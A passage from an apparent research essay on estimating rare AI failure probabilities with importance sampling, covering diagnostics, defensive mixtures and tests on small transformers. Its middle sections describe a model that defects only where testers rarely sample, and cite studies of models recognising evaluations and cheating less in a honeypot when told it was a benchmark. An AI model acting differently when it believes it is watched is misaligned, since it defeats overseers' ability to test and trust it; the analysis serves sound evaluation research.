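Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use an identity that extends this to any region. If $p_D$ and $q_D$ are the two distributions restricted to $D$ and rescaled, then

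$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_D\,\|\,q)=\log\frac{1}{q(D)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_D\,\|\,q_D).$$

The last term measures how badly the proposal spreads its draws within the region, and it is never negative. So $e^L$ is at least $1/q(D)$, however the proposal distributes its probability within $D$. For the chatbot, this lower bound is $10^{12}$. For the left tail of the normal example, $1/q$ is $2.5\times10^{10}$ and $e^L$ is $3.0\times10^{10}$.

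The condition on $r(X)$ matters a great deal. For the two tails together, $L$ is only 4.2, which suggests that 67 draws would be enough. But $r$ is about 1 for typical failures on the right and about 22 for those on the left, so the average describes neither. The first inequality is still true, but it is useless here because its limit on the relative error stays above 75% until $n$ reaches about $6\times10^{16}$.

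Beh and colleagues replace the average with an exact condition, for sequences of problems in which the event may become rarer. The ratio $\hat\mu_q/\mu$ converges to 1 if and only if $w(X)/(n\mu)$ converges to zero in probability, for a failure $X$ drawn from $q^*$. In the two-tail example, 15% of failures have a weight of at least 3.3 million, so $n$ would have to be far above $3.3\times10^6/0.00158$, or about 2 billion. They also show that whenever $q$ gives the event far less probability than $p$ does, some sample sizes are enough for naive sampling but not for importance sampling. For the chatbot's defection region, one such size is a billion draws, with which naive sampling would find about 1,000 defections and sampling from the generator would almost certainly find none.

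Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their formula may be of little practical use. To calculate $L$, an analyst needs detailed knowledge of the target distribution, and people use importance sampling because they don't have it.

### Diagnostics computed from the draws

Analysts therefore usually judge a run by its own draws, most often by whether the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the variance test is flawed. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance of the estimate is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-4\varepsilon$. The same size works for every target, every proposal that meets the support condition, and every quantity whose mean square under the target is at most 1. The number of draws needed for convergence can be arbitrarily larger, so a small estimated variance, though necessary for convergence,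 is not sufficient.

Their guaranteed sample size is about $2\times10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem only shows that the test can fail in principle. In practice, the test can fail at much smaller sample sizes. In one of their examples, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the total probability, which is 1. They compared the estimated standard deviation with the actual error for sample sizes up to a million and found it generally misleading.

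Several other checks use the weights:

- The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) offers a version based on KL divergence, which divides $n$ by the exponential of the divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights.
- The largest weight divided by the sum of the weights is the basis of the check that Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend. They average it over repeated runs and suggest accepting a sample size when the average is below, say, 0.01.
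- The Pareto shape statistic comes from fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest weights. Values above about 0.7 are a warning.
- The mean weight over all draws should be close to 1, because the weights average to exactly 1 under any proposal that covers the whole target.

The table shows what a typical run of a million draws would give in the two examples. The middle three rows use only the weights of the failures.

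| Check | Two tails | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reported relative standard error | 0.18% | 0.1% |
| Effective sample size | 228,000 of 500,000 hits | 500,000 of 500,000 hits |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 0.0008% | 0.0002% |
| Pareto shape | About −1 | No tail to fit, since all weights are equal |
| Mean weight | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Actual error of the estimate | 15% too low | 1,000 times too low |

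The KL version of the effective sample size would also be 500,000 for the chatbot. Chatterjee and Diaconis doubted that estimating the KL divergence would help, because an importance sampling estimate of it is inaccurate in the same cases.

Their own check did detect the lack of convergence in the coin example, where the weights vary gradually and a small sample already contains some large ones. In their counterexample, the proposal picks uniformly from $N$ points, while the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. A run much smaller than $N$ almost certainly doesn't include that point. The sampled weights are then all equal, so the largest is a tiny share of the total and the run passes the check.

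This mistake would show up in the mean weight, which would be 0.5 instead of 1. In general, the mean weight falls short of 1 by the target probability of whatever the run missed. The check can therefore reveal that the proposal misses a large part of the target, but a rare failure region is by definition a small part. Missing the chatbot's defection region lowers the mean weight by only one in a million, which is too little to detect when the mean weight varies randomly by about one in a thousand.

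Using all the draws for the other checks would not help either. In the two-tail example, it would produce a warning because the effective sample size would be only about a thousand. The sample size would be that low because the proposal rarely draws values around zero, where the target's ordinary values lie and no failures occur. The warning would therefore be the same if the left tail were harmless.

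These failures have a common cause, and a better formula can't remove it. Compare the chatbot with an identical one that behaves well in $D$. With the same random numbers, the two give identical results unless a draw lands in $D$, so for any diagnostic computed from the draws, weights and failures,

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid D\text{ defects})\le P(\text{alarm}\mid D\text{ is harmless})+n\,q(D).$$

The last term is one in a million here, so a diagnostic with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the defection at most 5.0001% of the time. Most of these checks would give a clear warning after a hit, but by then the testers would no longer need it. To do better before a hit, the testers need information from outside the sample, such as a list of suspect regions for which they can calculate $q$ directly.

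### Bounded relative error

A mathematical guarantee about the proposal can supply such information. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, say that an estimator has bounded relative error if $\sigma_q/\mu$ stays below a fixed constant $c$ however rare the event becomes. A fixed number of draws then gives the same relative accuracy for an event of probability $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-12}$.

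The property rules out the kind of blind spot in the examples. Suppose a region $R$ holds a share $s$ of the failure probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$q(R)\ge\frac{s^2}{1+c^2}.$$

If $c$ is 3, any region with a tenth of the failures has a proposal probability of at least 0.001, so 10,000 draws hit it at least ten times on average. For the two-tail proposal, $c$ is about 32,000.

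Even then, the error bars may be unreliable, because estimating the variance well involves the estimator's fourth moment. L'Ecuyer and colleagues therefore define stronger properties that bound higher moments, and they work out what these properties require of each path to failure in a class of models of highly reliable machines. A path to failure is a sequence of breakdowns and repairs that ends with the whole system down. In the notation used here, a path with share $s$ of the failure probability needs a proposal probability of at least the order of $s^{k/(k-1)}$ to keep the $k$-th moment bounded. For a path with a tenth of the failure probability, the minimum is about 0.01 for the second moment and 0.05 for the fourth, up to a constant factor.

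Engineers can check this condition because they specify the machine's components and how often each one breaks down. Testers of a language model have no such list of paths, so they can't show that $c$ is small. They also can't estimate $c$ from the draws, because a run that misses $D$ gives a small estimate even if $c$ is large.

### Adaptive proposals and the first failure mode

Testers who don't know where the failures are can use the cross-entropy method to find them. The method picks the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from $q^*$ within a convenient family of distributions. Since $q^*$ is unknown, the method approaches it in rounds. Each round draws from the current proposal, keeps the draws that came closest to failing, and refits the proposal to them using their importance weights.

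In the two-tail example, suppose the family consists of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and each round uses 1,000 draws and keeps the best 100.

1. The first proposal is centred at 0. The draws closest to failing are those above about 1.45 or below about −1.95, with some 74 on the right and 26 on the left. Their average is 0.8, so the next proposal is centred there.
2. From 0.8, the left side supplies an average of only 0.36 of the best 100 draws. In about 70% of runs it supplies none, and the proposal moves to about 2.45.
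3. From 2.45, 29% of draws are already above 3, so the method has reached the event. The probability of a draw below −3.5 is now about $10^{-9}$. A final refit to the failures moves the centre to about 3.3.

So a small early advantage for the right tail removes the left tail from all later samples. In the other 30% of runs, a left-hand draw with a large weight pulls the centre back towards zero in the second round. More draws per round would make the results less erratic but would not solve the problem, because the exact minimiser within this family is centred at 2.25 and gives the left tail a probability of only $4\times10^{-9}$.

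The method can do much better if it can also adjust the standard deviation. The best normal distribution then has mean 2.25 and standard deviation 2.5, and puts about 1% of its draws in the left tail. The method can find this proposal because the first round contains near misses on both sides. A trigger phrase may produce no near misses, since only two of its three words may have no effect.

When the sample contains only one kind of failure, extra flexibility can make coverage worse. The best normal fit to the failures above 3 has mean 3.28 and standard deviation 0.27, so the edge of the left tail is 25 standard deviations away. For a single tail, this narrow fit is a good choice. Beh and colleagues prove that the number of draws it needs doesn't grow as the event gets rarer, although their results also imply that the estimator's variance is infinite once the threshold is high enough. Some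 other adaptive schemes tune the proposal to reduce the estimated variance, and Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that these have the same flaws as the variance estimate.

### Waymo's intervals for rare driving events

Even when sampling misses no region, the usual confidence interval works badly for rare events. Rubino and Tuffin note that after a naive run without failures, it extends from zero to zero. The robotaxi company Waymo has to report intervals for events that are rare and unequally weighted. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Waymo's method.

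Waymo samples short segments from logs of real driving, favouring those that look interesting. It simulates these segments with the new software and automatically flags possible incidents, such as the car holding up traffic. It then samples some of the flagged events for human review, favouring those that a machine learning model scores as likely to be real. Each confirmed event gets a weight equal to one divided by its overall chance of reaching review, and the sum of the weights is an unbiased estimate of the rate.

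For the lower limit of a 90% interval, the method multiplies each observed weight by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, adds up the results, repeats this many times and takes the 5th percentile of the sums. For the upper limit, it adds one more term to each sum, the "next weight" times another random number from the same distribution, and takes the 95th percentile. The next weight stands for an event that the sample could have contained but didn't, so the upper limit is above zero even when the sample contains no events.

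In Waymo's simulations with a nominal 10% error rate, intervals from a simpler bootstrap method missed the true rate almost every time when confirmed events were very scarce. The new method's intervals usually missed it close to 10% of the time or less. One real data set had 38 events with fairly small weights and one event of another type with a large weight. With the 38 events alone, the rescaled rate estimate was 231, with a 90% interval from 149 to 472. Including the other event raised the estimate to 385 and widened the interval to 226 to 2,060.

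The method assumes that incidents in different segments are independent, that their number at least roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and that the automatic flagging misses no real incidents. Chen and colleagues note that giving unflagged segments some chance of review would relax the last assumption. Most important here, the analyst has to choose the next weight. The largest theoretically possible weight is often too big to give a useful limit, so Chen and colleagues recommend the larger of the biggest observed weight and an estimate of the typical weight. The estimate assumes that an event's chance of being sampled rises as a fixed power of its chance of being real. When sampling concentrated on likely events much more than this estimate assumed, the intervals missed the true rate more than 35% of the time at some small review budgets.

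That assumption fails for the chatbot, because a conversation in $D$ is certain to be a failure and is almost never sampled. If its testers based the next weight on the failures they had seen, their upper limit would be about $1.002\times10^{-9}$, a thousand times below the true value. If they used the theoretical maximum instead, the limit would be 3. Chen and colleagues describe measuring the quality of the sampling as an open problem.

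## A model that defects where testers sample least

The trigger phrase and the left tail had poor coverage by accident. To find the worst case, we can treat testing as a game. The tester picks a proposal $q$, then an opponent who knows $q$ picks any defection region $D$ with target probability $d$. The opponent stands in for whatever shaped the model's behaviour, which could be a plan or a side effect of training.

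Naive sampling uses $q=p$, so whichever region $D$ the opponent picks, $q(D)=d$ and $n$ draws hit it at least once with probability $1-(1-d)^n$. The tester would like a proposal that guarantees a higher probability.

### The pigeonhole argument

No such proposal exists. Split the target into $k=1/d$ parts $D_1,\dots,D_k$, each with target probability $d$. The probabilities that $q$ gives to the parts add up to at most 1, so

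$$\min_j q(D_j)\le\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}q(D_j)\le\frac1k=d.$$

This is the pigeonhole principle: a million parts can't each receive more than a millionth of the draws. The opponent picks the part with the smallest $q$, and the chance of a hit is then no better than with naive sampling. Precision doesn't improve either. If all the failures are in $D$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sigma_q^2=\sum_{x\in D}\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}-d^2\ge\frac{d^2}{q(D)}-d^2\ge d(1-d),$$

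which is the variance of naive sampling.

If $D$ is equally likely to be any of the parts, the tester does no better on average than with naive sampling, because the average of $q(D_j)$ over all the parts is at most $d$. This holds even if the opponent isn't hostile and doesn't know $q$. Using earlier results to choose each draw helps only slightly. Until the first hit, every result is "no failure", and $n$ draws can land in at most $n$ parts, so they hit a randomly chosen part with probability at most $nd$. When $nd$ is 1 or less, this bound is at most 1.58 times the chance of a hit under naive sampling.

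Any larger gain requires knowing something about where the failures are. Suppose the chatbot's testers know that the trigger is one of 1,000 phrases, each of which opens one real conversation in a million. They can start every test conversation with a phrase picked at random from the list, which makes $q(D)$ equal to 0.001, a thousand times its value under naive sampling. If the real trigger isn't on the list, $q(D)$ may be zero.

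Hesterberg gives an example where such knowledge was available. An electric utility wanted to estimate its probability of running out of oil during a three-month winter, which was about 0.003. A mixture of the target and one proposal that pushed all three months towards a shortage was about 12 times as efficient as naive sampling. Adding a separate proposal for each of the seven combinations of months that could cause a shortage raised this to 55 times. The utility could list every combination because the winter had only three months. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes proposals that cover the failure mechanisms "of which we are aware" in power grids and financial portfolios.

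### Targets that don't split evenly

The proof assumes that the target splits into parts of probability $d$ and that the opponent may choose any of them. A common message such as "hello" can break the first assumption, because its probability may be far above $d$ and nobody can divide it. The effect is usually small. Let common messages make up a share $h$ of the target, and let every other input have probability at most $\varepsilon$. If we fill each part with other inputs until its probability reaches $d$, then

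$$\min_j q(D_j)\le\frac{d+\varepsilon}{1-h-d}.$$

If half of all traffic consists of common messages and $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the best possible guarantee is about $2d$ instead of $d$.

It is harder to say whether a model could defect in any of the parts. A network can treat a region differently only if it can recognise it, and most ways of splitting the target produce collections of unrelated conversations. If only $K$ regions were possible and the tester could list them all, a proposal could give each one a probability of at least $1/K$, which beats naive sampling when $K$ is below $1/d$. But a network could easily recognise a great many regions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word openings, and spreading the draws evenly over them gives each one a probability of $10^{-12}$, the same coverage that the chatbot's trigger had.

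### The defensive mixture

Testers can use what they know about ordinary failures without giving up the guarantee of naive sampling entirely. Hesterberg's defensive mixture draws from the target with probability $a$ and from a specialised proposal $q_0$ the rest of the time:

$$q_a(x)=a\,p(x)+(1-a)\,q_0(x).$$

Since $q_a(x) \ge a\,p(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/a$, and $q_a(D) \ge a\,p(D)$ for every region $D$, including the one the opponent would choose. Each draw has to come entirely from one of the two sources, because mixing them token by token gives a much weaker lower bound.

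The cap on the weights also limits the variance:

$$\sigma_{q_a}^2=\sum_x\frac{f(x)^2p(x)^2}{q_a(x)}-\mu^2\le\frac{\mu}{a}-\mu^2.$$

For a rare event, the variance is therefore at most about $1/a$ times that of naive sampling. With $a=0.1$, the per-draw variance in the chatbot example falls from 1 to $10^{-5}$. A hit in $D$ now has a weight of 10, so in a run of a million draws it adds $10^{-5}$ to the estimate, rather than the 1 it added before.

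The region's probability under the mixture is now $10^{-7}$. At least one of a million draws lands in the region with probability $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%. With thirty million draws, the probability is $1-e^{-3}$, or 95%. The table shows how the choice of $a$ affects the chatbot's testers.

| Share from target, $a$ | Chance of hitting $D$ in a million draws | Draws for a 95% chance | Relative error for $p(B)$ in a million draws |
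|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 3 trillion | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 300 million | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 30 million | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 6 million | 0.17% |
| 1 | 63% | 3 million | 3,200% |

Hesterberg generally uses values of $a$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger ones for harder problems. The upper end suits defection better, because in the table, going from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the estimate of $p(B)$ only slightly worse, and the testers need a fifth as many draws to find $D$. Hesterberg also recommends taking exactly $an$ draws from the target rather than a random number. In the oil study, this made one of the cost estimates four times as efficient.

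A defensive mixture can be much less accurate than $q_0$ alone if $q_0$ is nearly perfect. Owen and Zhou solved this problem in 2000 with control variates, which are quantities whose true average the analyst already knows. The proposals supply them for free. Each component $q_j$ of a mixture $q_\alpha$ sums to 1, so the ratio $q_j(x)/q_\alpha(x)$ averages exactly 1 over draws from the mixture. If a particular sample gives a different average, the analyst can use the difference to correct the estimate:

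$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{f(x_i)p(x_i)-\sum_j\beta_j q_j(x_i)}{q_\alpha(x_i)}+\sum_j\beta_j.$$

With the best coefficients $\beta_j$, the variance is at most $\min_j\sigma_{q_j}^2/(n\alpha_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the share of draws from component $j$. As He and Owen explain, the estimate is at least as good as one that uses only the best component's share of the draws, even if the analyst doesn't know which component is best. If the chatbot had no defection region, a mixture with $a=0.1$ would therefore increase the standard error by at most about 5%.

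Even with the guarantee, analysts can't detect a region that the sample missed, because they estimate the coefficients from the same draws. At $a=0.1$, about 90% of million-draw runs contain no hit in $D$ and still give an estimate of about $10^{-9}$.

Testers can add components for many suspected triggers with little increase in variance. By He and Owen's bound, requiring at least ten draws from each of 100 components in a million-draw run raises the best achievable variance by about 0.1%. If one component always opens with the right phrase, all ten of its draws are hits. The target share still gives some protection if every guess is wrong.

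### What testers can claim after no hits

As in the chatbot example, a run of $n$ draws without a defection limits $q(D)$ to about $3/n$. Combined with the floor $q(D)\ge a\,p(D)$, this gives

$$p(D)\le\frac{q(D)}{a}\le\frac{3}{an}$$

with 95% confidence. For $a=0.1$ and a million draws, the limit is $3\times10^{-5}$. At a billion conversations a day, that would still allow 30,000 defections a day. Bringing the limit down to one a day would take $3\times10^{10}$ draws.

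The limit is the same as $an$ naive draws would give, so the specialised proposal doesn't improve it. Testers also don't need to compute any weights to get this limit, which is useful when the target is real traffic, because they can replay past conversations but can't calculate how probable each one was.

Without a ceiling on the weights, no comparable limit exists. Suppose a tester wants to claim that $p(D)$ is at most 1%. The support condition allows a region with a target probability of 2% and a proposal probability of $10^{-12}$, and a million draws would almost certainly miss it. The claim needs a minimum proposal probability for every region that large. If $w$ is the importance weight and the tester fixes a threshold $C$ in advance, the general version is

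$$p(D)\le\frac{3C}{n}+P_p(w>C).$$

The last term is the share of the target on which weights exceed $C$. A defensive mixture makes it zero when $C=1/a$. For other proposals, a tester who can compute weights could estimate it by drawing inputs from the target, without running the model.

By the pigeonhole argument, for any proposal $q$ there is a region with target probability just under $3/n$ that $n$ independent draws miss more than 5% of the time. If we don't know where the model defects, no proposal can therefore support a 95% upper limit much below $3/n$, which naive sampling already provides. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replay tests could estimate the rate of rare catastrophic failures by skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and correcting for this afterwards. This could work well for failures that the skew makes more common in the sample. For other failures, the limit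 would be weaker than with the same number of unskewed replays.

The limit depends on the testers recognising defections. If their automatic grader catches only half, the limit doubles. It also depends on the model treating a draw from the target exactly as it would treat the same conversation in deployment, and a model that can recognise a test might not do so.

### How well models recognise tests

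To exploit poor coverage deliberately, a model would have to distinguish the tester's samples from real use and behave differently on them. Researchers often measure how well a model distinguishes the two by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers outscored that developer's older ones. Li and colleagues also report that the best scores in a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues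 were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

AUROC describes how well typical transcripts can be told apart, but the opponent in the game needs only a tiny region. As a rough guide, suppose the scores for tests and real conversations follow two normal curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.89, conversations like the one in a million real ones that look least like tests would make up only about $4\times10^{-11}$ of the tests, so tests would underrepresent them by a factor of 23,000. At 0.76, the factor would be about 230. Nobody has measured whether the scores follow these curves that far into the tails, and 746 transcripts are far too few to show it.

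A model could not detect a test whose inputs were all drawn from the target distribution and looked exactly like real use. Replayed conversations come close to this. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. In alignment evaluations, 1.2% to 26.8% of responses included explicit reasoning that the model was being tested, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about how the model is being overseen, or "metagaming", appeared in 62% to 76% of responses in alignment evaluations and 0.12% in production. On every measure, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

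Replays are harder to make realistic when a model uses software tools, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

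The model family that wrote a conversation may be another cue that survives in replays. Li and colleagues found that it affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. A replay made before release usually contains earlier replies from an older model. If that model is from the same family as the one being tested, the cue could be weaker than in Li and colleagues' mixed data.

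These measurements could understate how often models recognise tests. Li and colleagues treat the answers to their questions as an upper bound on awareness, but the bound holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

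### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models in which the ability to detect a test could differ substantially from the tendency to change behaviour because of it.

The clearest sign of a change in the feared direction comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The task was a honeypot, an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers one environment and an announced test, which is easier to recognise than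 a disguised one, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it shows that a current model can behave better because it believes it is being tested.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a larger comparison. They tested whether six models respected warnings while working as coding agents, and compared the results with similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57% to 84% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

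A model's belief about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

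These experiments show that some models have the abilities they would need to deliberately defect where testers rarely sample, but that those abilities don't yet work together reliably. None of the experiments shows a model actually doing this.

### A model that doesn't know the proposal

The opponent in the proof knows $q$ exactly. A real model would have to guess it, but may not need to guess well. A model that defects only when it sees something common in real use and hard for testers to imitate, such as months of consistent company email, will tend not to defect on the tester's draws, even if it knows nothing else about them.

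Defection can also end up in poorly covered regions without any strategy on the model's part. Developers usually train a model to stop failing on the inputs their tests find. If they keep drawing from the same generator and fixing the failures they find, the remaining failures will mostly be in regions where the generator rarely samples. A final million draws from that generator is then a weak test, because it is unlikely to find what ten million earlier draws missed. Drawing part of the final sample from a different source avoids this problem.

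A model that does try to spot tests can mistake a test for deployment or deployment for a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were deployed still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tasks in which models often reasoned at one point that an internet service was real and at another that it was simulated.

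A model that mistakes real use for a test defects less often, which reduces the harm but also makes $p(D)$ smaller and harder to measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some high-stakes tasks may look like tests wherever they occur. A model would then be as suspicious of the task in deployment as in the test, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative.

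The opposite mistake, taking a test for real use, gives testers a chance to catch the model. If a model would defect whenever it believed a situation was real, and it mistook one test in 10,000 for real use, then 30,000 tests would expose it with 95% probability. The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect this kind of mistake by estimating very small probabilities. But a more selective model would also wait for a good opportunity to defect. If only one test in a million offered one, and the model's mistakes were independent of these opportunities, the combined rate would be $10^{-10}$, and testers would need about 30 billion tests for the same chance of catching it.

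## Small transformers with known rare-output probabilities

We can only tell how far off a rare-event estimate is if we know the true probability. Nobody knows it for a large language model, but we can run a very small one billions of times to measure it. Wu and Hilton did this for many rare outputs, then checked how close several methods that use less compute, including importance sampling, came to the measured probabilities.

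The experiments used three transformers, the standard kind of language model, with one, two and four layers. The rare event, which stood in for a catastrophe, was the model assigning the highest next-token probability to one particular token from a vocabulary of about 48,000. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words, Spanish fragments and Python code. Each distribution had a fixed input length, between 21 and 34 tokens, and every token was drawn independently.

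For each model and distribution, they ran $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed every method roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs. With that many runs, naive sampling has a 48% chance of finding the most common of these tokens at least once, and a 0.007% chance of finding the rarest.

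The brute-force values are imprecise for the lowest probabilities. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative error of nearly 50%. That is still small compared with the errors the methods can make.

### Tilting each token separately

The first importance sampling method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It keeps the tokens independent but makes some of them more likely. Let $p_i(v)$ be the target probability of token $v$ in position $i$, and let $M_t(x)$ be the logit of the target token $t$, which is the score the model gives it before choosing an output. The proposal is

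$$q_i(v)\propto p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}.$$

The score $s_i(v)$ estimates how much token $v$ in position $i$ raises the target's logit on average. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the scores tilt the proposal. If one token scores 3 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is 20 times as large as under $p$ when $T=1$, but only 1.8 times as large when $T=5$.

The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal on the scores, so the method refines both in rounds:

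1. Set all the scores to zero, which makes the first proposal equal to $p$.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and calculate the usual importance sampling estimate from them.
3. For each of these inputs, compute the gradient of the target's logit. This gives a straight-line prediction of how the logit would change if a different token stood in each position.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and blend them with those of earlier batches to get new scores.
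5. Repeat for 256 batches and average the 256 estimates.

The exponential is never zero, so every proposal meets the support condition. Each batch's proposal is also fixed before the batch is drawn, so each batch's estimate is unbiased, and so is their average.

The weakness is that each token gets its score separately. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens match. Putting "cat" in the last position then helps only if the token before it is also "cat", so no token gets a much better average score than the rest. If the proposal happens to favour "cat" in both positions, later gradients can reinforce this and make "dog dog" rarer than under $p$. The cross-entropy method lost the left tail in the two-tail example in much the same way.

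### A random walk towards the target

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

This can capture any interaction between tokens, but there are far too many inputs to calculate $Z$ or to draw from $q$ directly. The method therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each input in proportion to $q(x)$ if it runs for long enough. One step goes as follows:

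1. Pick a random position in the current input $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit there, and draw a replacement token that favours those the gradient predicts will raise the logit.
3. Move to the new input $x'$ with probability $\min(1,r)$, and otherwise stay at $x$. Here
$$r=\frac{q(x')\,\phi(x\mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'\mid x)},$$
where $\phi(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of suggesting $x'$ from $x$. The unknown $Z$ cancels.

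The experiment ran 32 walks in parallel, each starting from a random draw from $p$. It discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk and recorded the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 inputs.

The importance weights still need $Z$, so the method estimates it from the same walk, using the fact that $e^{-M_t(x)/T}$ averages $1/Z$ under $q$. Substituting this into the estimate gives

$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\sum_j f(x_j)\,e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}.$$

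MHIS uses the self-normalised estimate from the first section, so it isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, even though it was the best method on the largest model.

A simplified case shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose that ordinary inputs all have a target logit of 0, and that failures, the inputs that produce the target, have a logit of 20 and a total probability of $10^{-8}$. With $T=1$, the walk should spend 83% of its time on failures and 17% on ordinary inputs, and the formula returns $10^{-8}$. If the walk spent only 1% of its time on ordinary inputs, the estimate would be 20 times too high. The estimate would be 1 if the walk never left the failures, and 0 if it never found them.

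In general, a walk that stays within a region $R$ converges on the failure probability *within* $R$. That can be far too high if $R$ is a narrow neighbourhood of known failures, or too low if $R$ leaves out a defection region. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimated $Z$ mattered little in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on 65,536 ordinary draws from $p$ instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. It records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits in a final linear step. It then rescales them so that different directions are uncorrelated, and picks the direction of the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output the target token.

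The method splits each recorded activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$. It then pairs every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different inputs. This gives $65{,}536^2$, or 4.3 billion, synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. Sorting the values of $a$ lets the method count these without checking every pair.

The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent. The rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which is weaker. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. When the assumption fails, the synthetic activations don't follow the true distribution and the estimate is biased.

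The benefit also depends on both parts contributing. In an idealised case where the target appears only if the sum of two equally important parts is very large, QLD needs about $1/\sqrt{\mu}$ samples, or 32,000 for a probability of $10^{-9}$. If one part alone decides the outcome, QLD needs a billion, as many as naive sampling. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than its normal budget, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than the importance sampling methods. They conclude that the independence assumption limited its performance.

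They also tested a simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

### Scoring the estimates

Squared error is a poor way to score estimates of small probabilities, because guessing zero for everything would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $\mu$ to the estimate $\hat\mu$:

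$$\text{loss}=\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-\ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-1.$$

An exact estimate scores 0. The loss is very lopsided:

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | $1000-6.9-1\approx992$ |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too high | $0.001+6.9-1\approx5.9$ |
| Zero | Infinite |

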